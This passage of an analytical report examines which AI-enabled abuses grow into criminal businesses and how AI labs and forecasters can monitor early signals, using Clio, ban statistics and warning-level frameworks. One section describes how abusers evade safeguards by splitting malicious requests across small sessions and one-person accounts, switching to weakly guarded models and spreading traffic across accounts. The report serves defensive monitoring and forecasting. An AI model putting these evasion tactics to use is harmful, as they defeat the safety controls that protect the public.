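Operators need to advertise to other criminals only if they trade with them. The Storm botnet probably sent spam for its own owners, and the dating-app studio ran its own apps, so neither needed to advertise this way. The signal in the first row of the table is therefore more likely to appear in trades with open markets, and a closed group could build an equally large business without producing it.

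### The same signals in abuses that stalled

All eight abuses grew, at least in some form, so the table cannot show how often the same signals lead to nothing. Several other abuses had similar signals but stayed small or did not last:

- Criminal chatbots were cheap and on sale ready-made.
- AI-voiced mass calling could draw on cheap voices and existing phone carriers.
- Anonymous marketplaces listed most components of cybercrime, but few sold well.
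- Fake antivirus software had promoters on commission.

The earliest signals in the table also appeared in abuses that stalled or collapsed. Recovery best separates lasting abuses from these. The fake antivirus trade did not resume after the crackdown, and the imitation of President Biden was never repeated. But recovery is one of the latest signals, because it usually becomes visible only once volume is rising. The four examples are also hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

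*Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, offers an explanation of why some cybercrimes stall, treating criminals as entrepreneurs running technology start-ups. In Hughes and colleagues' summary of the framework, a new crime needs certain preconditions, has to overcome barriers such as skill, and must find a way to scale up. It can then run into bottlenecks, active defenders or saturation, where competitors exhaust the available resources. The first two rows of the table mostly concern the early stages. No row directly measures bottlenecks or saturation, although these often decide whether growth continues.

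Criminals also lack outside investment. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, they are trying to run a start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They have to pay for growth out of profits, so an abuse that earns little at first may never become efficient. Anderson and colleagues suggest their framework may help predict which crimes will succeed, but they base it on case studies, so it has the same selection problem.

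### Why advertised prices mislead

Price lists can mislead, because in some criminal markets most of the goods may be fake. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio examined studies of public chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers and bank logins. Advertised prices were $0.50 to $12 for cards with thousands of dollars available. Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell something worth $2,000 for 50 cents.

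Their answer is that buyers cannot tell honest sellers from "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing. A seller can also sell the same card many times. The economist George Akerlof had shown that this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. Suppose goods vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, the owner of a good of quality q will sell for anything above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q. If everyone could see the quality, every good would sell. If only sellers can see it, at any price p only goods of quality below p are on offer. Their average quality is p/2, so buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, and nothing sells.

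Herley and Florêncio also estimated how much cheating would explain the card prices. They took an average fraud of $350 per stolen card and supposed that banks prevent 90% of it, leaving $35. If a card costs $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, each purchase must bring in $7 on average. That is a fifth of $35, so 80% of the cards would be fake. The inputs are rough, and none of the studies they reviewed had confirmed a completed sale.

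Estimates based on advertised goods can be far too high. The security company Symantec valued the cards it saw on offer at up to $5.3 billion, although the sellers were asking for only $163 million in total. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gives about $82 million, and they considered even that estimate high.

They also concluded that the goods sold openly are easy to get but hard to turn into money. Criminals who can do the whole job form gangs and avoid the open market, leaving it to newcomers and the people who cheat them. A surge in adverts for one step may therefore mean that criminals are stuck at the next. Inflated estimates also do harm, because they attract newcomers who send spam and phishing emails even if they earn almost nothing from them.

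The argument is weaker where buyers can test what they buy. A buyer can quickly check that a fake social media account works, but cannot easily check whether someone else has bought the same stolen card, so advertised prices for accounts are better evidence than those for stolen cards.

### Why loss surveys mislead

Estimates of what cybercrime costs often come from surveys, in which one wrong answer can greatly inflate the total. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) shows that these estimates are usually calculated by adding up the losses respondents report, then multiplying by the population divided by the number of respondents. If 1,000 people represent a country of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who wrongly reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Honest answers cannot cancel this out, because nobody reports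 a negative loss.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) reports in its abstract that one or two responses can supply most of an estimate of cybercrime losses. Even truthful answers can produce a wrong estimate, because a few victims suffer most of the losses and a sample may include too many of them or none. The Register (2011) compared the effect to surveys of sexual behaviour, in which a few boastful men can distort the average.

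The FBI's loss figures add up the losses in complaints people filed, rather than scaling up from a sample, but large losses still have a strong effect on them. One transfer the size of Arup's $25 million would make up nearly 3% of the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related fraud. The number of complaints is therefore a steadier measure than the sum lost. Surveys that ask only whether someone has been a victim, like those on nudification among teenagers, also avoid outliers, because each respondent counts as at most one victim.

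### Forums where criminals really trade

Some criminal markets overcome cheating. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, compared 23 forums. They classed a forum as successful if they could match one of its sellers to someone charged with selling the same kind of goods or services. They searched for 836 online names used by 480 indicted cybercriminals and found firm matches for only 25, spread over nine forums.

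The only individual feature that clearly distinguished successful forums was that their administrators were more likely to stay out of the trade, which let them settle disputes impartially. Other differences were less clear. Successful forums were more likely to vet sellers or charge them for their status, and about 78% of them had a working system for disputes, compared with 57% of the others.

Successful forums were typically less active than the others. Their median was about 480,000 posts, compared with about 2.4 million for the rest, although the largest forum, with 62 million posts, was successful. Campobasso and colleagues suggest that the easily found forums attract beginners. A count of posts about a new abuse is therefore weak evidence that it is becoming an industry, unless the person counting knows how the forums deal with cheats.

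The study has selection problems. Sellers whom the police never caught did not count toward whether a forum was "successful", and administrators of at least five forums had removed posts, apparently to hide evidence after arrests. The researchers also recorded the forums' rules in 2022 and 2023, but the charges dated from 2011 to 2021. Because only nine forums were successful, they treated their statistical tests as a guide to discussion, not as proof.

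### Dull work as a limit on growth

Criminal services also need people to keep them running. Collier and colleagues read discussions on criminal forums and interviewed people who ran booters, services that sell attacks on websites. The operators spent most of their time on tedious work such as finding new servers and dealing with customers. Hosting companies kept shutting the booters down. Volunteers and low-paid staff moderated forums, some for around $20 a month.

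Few people with the skills to manage a booter's servers wanted the job, and when a server manager left, the booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Smaller services often resold the capacity of larger ones instead of maintaining their own. One operator said that 70% of his attack power came from other sites. An observer might therefore count dozens of booters when only a few supplied most of the attacks. This concentration is also a reason to look for choke points.

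The work earned little respect among hackers, and many people lost interest. One operator said he had lost all motivation after almost a year. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring* reports that people leave these trades through burnout far more often than through the justice system. A service can therefore disappear without enforcement, and today's suppliers may be gone in a year. Growing customer complaints about downtime could be an early sign of decline.

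Hughes and colleagues consider this dull maintenance work a key barrier to scale. They expect criminals to use the same AI tools as ordinary businesses for administration and customer service. If AI took over the maintenance, burnout would limit these services less.

### How crime follows new products

Criminologists have described a similar rise and fall in thefts of new products. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) divide a product's life into innovation, growth, mass marketing and saturation, and argue that most thefts happen in the middle two stages. Few people wanted early laptops, for example. As prices fell and demand grew, thieves had more laptops to steal and more people to sell them to. Felson and Clarke expected thefts to decline once most people could afford a laptop, as had happened with calculators.

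*Target Suitability and the Crime Drop*, by Tilley, Farrell and Clarke, describes the rise in crime of the 1960s and 1970s as an unintended side effect of changes in everyday life. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of annual burglary rates in that period was the weight of the smallest television on sale. Lighter sets were easier to carry away. Many other things changed in those decades, so the match does not prove that lighter televisions caused the burglaries, but it does show that a useful signal can come from the lawful market, where anyone can measure it.

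The first half of this cycle fits several of the eight cases. Nudification apps spread after open image models did, and robocalls after internet telephony. The second half fits badly, because spam and robocalls stayed at high volume long after email and phones had become everyday products. Stolen laptops lose their appeal when most people can afford new ones, but fraudsters want money, which is worth just as much after everyone has a phone.

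Resold access to AI models is more like a stolen laptop, because thieves are selling the product itself. Cheaper legal access should shrink their market, except among people AI companies refuse to serve.

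## What AI labs and forecasters can monitor

Abusers use a different supplier at each step, so no single company sees all the early signals. The dating-app studio, for example, ran its chats through AI companies, distributed its apps through Apple and Google, and took payments through outside processors. Anyone monitoring such a business has to know which companies can see each step and turn their observations into numbers that someone can record regularly.

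### Who can see what

AI labs see prompts and the accounts that send them. Payment firms, app stores, registrars (which sell web addresses) and phone companies each see one other step in the abuse. Outsiders see whatever abusers have to show to customers, recruits or courts. The table lists a suggested measure for each sign.

| Observer | Sign | Measurable form |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Linked accounts | Accounts that share a card, proxy or device, and the share of them sitting idle |
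| AI labs | Shared prompts | Apparently unrelated accounts that send the same long instruction in one week |
| AI labs | Round-the-clock use | Requests per account per day, and the longest pause in 24 hours |
| AI labs | Trial runs | Varied, mostly refused requests per day from one group of accounts |
| AI labs | Return after a ban | Share of banned operations that return within 30 days |
| Payment firms | Replacement of lost accounts | Days until a seller who lost card payments can take cards again |
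| App stores | Copies of one app | Apps that share code or payment pages under different names |
| Registrars | Bulk buying | Web addresses that one buyer registers in a week |
| Phone companies | Disposable numbers | Median number of days a calling number stays in use |
| Outsiders | Prices | Price of 1,000 working accounts |
| Outsiders | Traffic | Monthly visits to a fixed list of sites |
| Outsiders | Adverts | Number of separate sellers, and the share that deliver a test order |
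| Outsiders | Job posts | New adverts per month for chat or video work in places known for scam compounds |
| Outsiders | Court records | New cases per quarter that name a supplier |

Some of these measures can mislead, such as the median time banned operations take to return. Suppose a lab bans ten operations and four come back, after 2, 5, 8 and 20 days. The median for those four is 6.5 days, which makes returns look alarmingly fast because it leaves out the other six, which never returned or returned unrecognised. The share known to return within 30 days, here 40%, is a fairer figure.

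Account prices should be measured per working account, as Twitter's mass suspension showed. If a seller charges $100 for 1,000 accounts and a quarter of them fail, 1,000 working accounts cost about $133.

Job adverts can reveal a scam operation that never advertises to other criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to make social media adverts for "chatter" jobs. The adverts promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. Ordinary employers also offer these benefits, so the useful signal is an increase in such adverts in a place already known for scam compounds.

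### How labs connect accounts

A lab that judges one conversation at a time will overlook misuse spread across conversations that each look harmless. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns across many conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group.

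In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. Another group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Several others were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users varied their format enough to get past a simple search for repeated text, but grouping conversations by meaning still put them together.

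Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A forecaster who used the number of flags to measure abuse would have counted some harmless conversations and missed many real violations.

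Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it can miss a single extreme case. This matters less for industrialised abuse, which depends on repetition, but a new form of abuse may still be too rare to detect in its first weeks.

Total bans are a worse measure. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 in the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This almost eightfold rise could mean more abuse, better detection or resellers opening accounts in bulk. The 2026 editions also mention bans for breaking the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, which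 the August 2025 edition does not, so the older figures may not count the same things. Counting separate operations would be more useful.

### Sharing findings

Labs depend on each other to detect abuse because abusers use several companies' products. OpenAI said in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. In October 2025, it described an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

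Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says its leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after WhatsApp sent it a lead, and later passed further signs of the activity to other companies and the authorities. After the dating-app case, Anthropic published the studio's web addresses and identified its app store accounts to Apple and Google. The number of days between one company's ban and the next company's would show how well this sharing works, but the companies do not seem to publish it.

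### Privacy and models that run privately

Monitoring conversations intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. *Clio* acknowledges that users may find such a system invasive. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries of chats, describes the protections for ordinary research. Anthropic discards small groups of chats, such as those with fewer than 50, and a model grades each remaining group's summary for privacy.

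When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum cluster size and the privacy grading, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This helps with early detection because new kinds of abuse start small, but outsiders see only what Anthropic decides to publish. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests that labs could watch some users more closely than others, such as unverified accounts or accounts active around an election. It also points out that no third party was checking whether AI companies catch particular misuses.

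Clio leaves out trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists abuse of such agreements as one way state-linked researchers get round its controls.

Labs cannot monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download, when people run them on their own computers. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally.

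A fall in the misuse that labs detect could therefore mean that abusers have moved to private models. To track abuse of those models, Goldstein and Sastry recommend using journalism, criminal forums, leaked chat logs and other public evidence. This approach has worked for the nudification trade, which researchers measured from links, prices and site visits without seeing any prompts.

### Judging a new misuse in three stages

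Goldstein and Sastry's framework is a way to judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular harm. PPOu stands for its three stages:

- **Plausibility:** can the system do it at all? Testers try to make it happen, usually before release.
- **Performance:** how well, cheaply and reliably does it work compared with the tools abusers already have?
- **Observed use:** do people really use it this way, who are they, and how often?

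A "no" at the first stage is weak evidence, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results.

The second stage can correct alarms raised by the first. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with a search engine, and later studies that did had less clear results. Similarly, some of the criminal chatbots of 2023 could write phishing emails, but free models could too.

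Ethics limits these tests. Researchers safely sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the AI letters only slightly less often, but it would be unethical to give a propaganda agency a new model to see what it would do.

The performance stage is the most useful for predicting whether an abuse will become an industry, because it can estimate the cost of each attempt and the chance that it succeeds. A lab that reports only whether its model completed a harmful task gives forecasters neither number. It could instead report the cost per success and compare it with what abusers pay now, such as a scam worker's wage for the same hours of conversation. The framework doesn't cover who will sell the parts or whether the abuse will resume after enforcement, so a misuse can pass all three stages and never become a business.

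### Indications and warning

US intelligence analysts developed a method called "indications and warning" during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches and military build-ups. An indicator is something to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Agencies can agree in advance how to respond as evidence builds up, so they do not have to invent responses in a crisis.

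*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven indicators, including deception and resistance to shutdown. It sets warning levels from 0, where nobody has seen any sign, to 5, where control has failed and harm is widespread. Signs seen only in research count as level 1, and isolated cases in real use count as level 2.

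They did not design the scale for misuse, but it could be adapted like this:

| Level | Evidence | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has made it work | Include it in routine tests |
| 1 | Testers can do it cheaply | Choose measures and record a baseline |
| 2 | Isolated real cases | Search for linked accounts and tell other companies |
| 3 | Several unrelated operators, or parts on sale that work | Limit the feature for unverified users |
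| 4 | Volume rises and operators return after bans | Act together on shared suppliers |
| 5 | Volume stays high despite joint action | Change the product or the law, and help victims |

AI-voiced mass calling would be at level 2 and nudification at level 4 or 5. The criminal chatbots would have reached level 3 in 2023, because several worked, but gone no further. Because abuse can stall at level 3, responses at that level should be easy to reverse. Waiting until level 4 to respond is safer for innocent users, but by then the signals are no longer early. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see a similar problem with loss of control, since a system that reaches their fourth level may already be in use at scale.

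### A worked forecast

Neither method gives a probability, but a forecaster can calculate one from three numbers. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 10 of 100 new patterns of misuse will become industries. If a signal appears in 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90, it appears in 8 patterns that industrialise and 18 that do not. A forecaster who sees the signal should put the chance of industrialisation at about 31% (8 in 26), and one who looks for it and finds nothing should put it at about 3% (2 in 74).

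A second, independent signal with the same rates would appear in 80% of the 8 patterns (6.4) and 20% of the 18 (3.6). Seeing both signals raises the chance to 6.4 in 10, or 64%.

Odds make the calculation quicker. They start at 1 to 9, and each signal multiplies them by 80/20, or 4. One signal gives odds of 4 to 9, and two give 16 to 9.

The chance that a pattern of abuse will industrialise depends heavily on how often such patterns do, and nobody knows that rate. If only 2 in 100 industrialise, one signal raises the chance to about 8% and two raise it to 25%.

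The second signal deserves full weight only if it is independent. This means that among the patterns that industrialise, those with the first signal are no more likely than the rest to have the second, and that the same holds among the patterns that do not. Real signals seldom meet this condition, for several reasons:

- One event can cause both. The release of open image models lowered the cost of fake nudes and also gave sellers a ready-made part.
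- One person can produce many signs. A single seller posted 11 of the 25 adverts for criminal chatbots.
- Two reports can share a source. Verizon's study of data breaches, for example, used some of Anthropic's data.

Suppose the second signal appears in 90% of the patterns with the first signal that industrialise and in 60% of those that do not. Both signals would then appear in 7.2 patterns that industrialise and 10.8 that do not, so seeing the second signal raises the chance that a pattern will industrialise from 31% to only 40%. Forecasters should look for signals with different causes and different observers, such as a lab's count of shared prompts and an outsider's count of job adverts.

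### A question with a definite answer

A forecast is easier to check if it names a source, a threshold and a date. For example:

*Will the FBI's annual internet crime report for 2026, published by 30 June 2027, count at least 45,000 complaints that refer to AI?*

The FBI's report for 2025 listed 22,364 complaints, so the threshold is about double. The question should be void if the FBI misses the deadline or drops the category. Complaints lag behind the abuse, but that is acceptable because the count is only used to resolve the forecast. Forecasters can use the early signals to choose a probability. However, publicity may teach victims to mention AI, so complaints could double without fraud doubling.

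### What earlier forecasts got right

Long-range forecasts have a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 such forecasts from 16 papers, and in most of the papers fewer than half succeeded. They also describe US government analysts in the 1980s who feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities.

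The best-known forecast of AI misuse came from Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors in February 2018. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, writes that they considered only technologies that already existed or were likely within five years. They expected AI attacks to be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute.

Forecasters were right that AI would make targeted attacks cheaper to scale, as the dating studio and the extortionist who attacked 17 organisations showed. They were partly right that attacks would become harder to attribute. Anthropic now says an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, though it has still attributed many attacks. The evidence that AI makes attacks more effective is weaker, since most AI-run influence operations reached few people.

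The forecasters' timing was reasonable for the technology, but they expected businesses to be built on it sooner than they were. Chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation arrived within the five years, but most of the AI scams and all of the AI-run intrusions in the earlier sections came later. The forecasters were less successful at predicting the victims. Cussins's summary mentions manipulated video as a political threat, but the largest trade in fake images targets private individuals, mostly women and girls.

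In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London asked experts to rank 20 crimes that AI might make possible. Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked first, four years before criminals used it to take about $25 million from Arup. Tailored phishing also ranked high, but so did the use of driverless vehicles as weapons, which has not become a business. The experts considered harm, profit, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop, but not whether or when suppliers would appear.

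### How abusers adapt

Once an indicator is public, abusers can try to avoid it. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a Chinese operation that studied Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems. The operation's staff planned backup accounts and kept the accounts' activity separate so Facebook would not notice the coordination.

Other abusers divide up the work. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over small sessions. Abusers can also switch models. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and another lab's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

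Evasion costs money, however. To hide its peak traffic by sending as few requests per account as Moonshot did, Alibaba would have needed about 540,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Even at an assumed ten cents each, these would have cost $54,000, and Alibaba would have had to replace them after every mass ban.

The most durable indicators track things a business needs. A scam compound can reword its job adverts, but it still has to find workers. A seller who wants strangers as customers has to let them find the shop. Labs can keep their exact thresholds secret, as long as someone independent can check them.

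### The cost of acting too early

Acting on a weak signal harms people who have done nothing wrong. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of appeals and 0.14% of all bans, but some wrongly banned users probably never appealed.

Grouping accounts can also bring suspicion on accounts that show no misuse themselves. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for a drone swarm, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A link to a bad account is a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

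The worked forecast can help decide how strongly to respond. Let P be the chance that the misuse will industrialise, B the benefit of acting if it does, and C the cost of acting if it does not. Acting is worthwhile when

P × B > (1 − P) × C

With one signal, the probability that the alarm is true (P) is 31%. An action that would cost $100,000 if the alarm were false is then worthwhile only if it would save more than $225,000 if the alarm were true. With two independent signals, P is 64% and the action needs to save only about $56,000. One signal can therefore justify closer review or a warning to other companies, but blocking a popular feature usually needs more evidence.

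Acting early can also leave investigators with less information. A lab that waited to find both of Alibaba's account pools before banning either could have closed them together, but the copying would have continued in the meantime.
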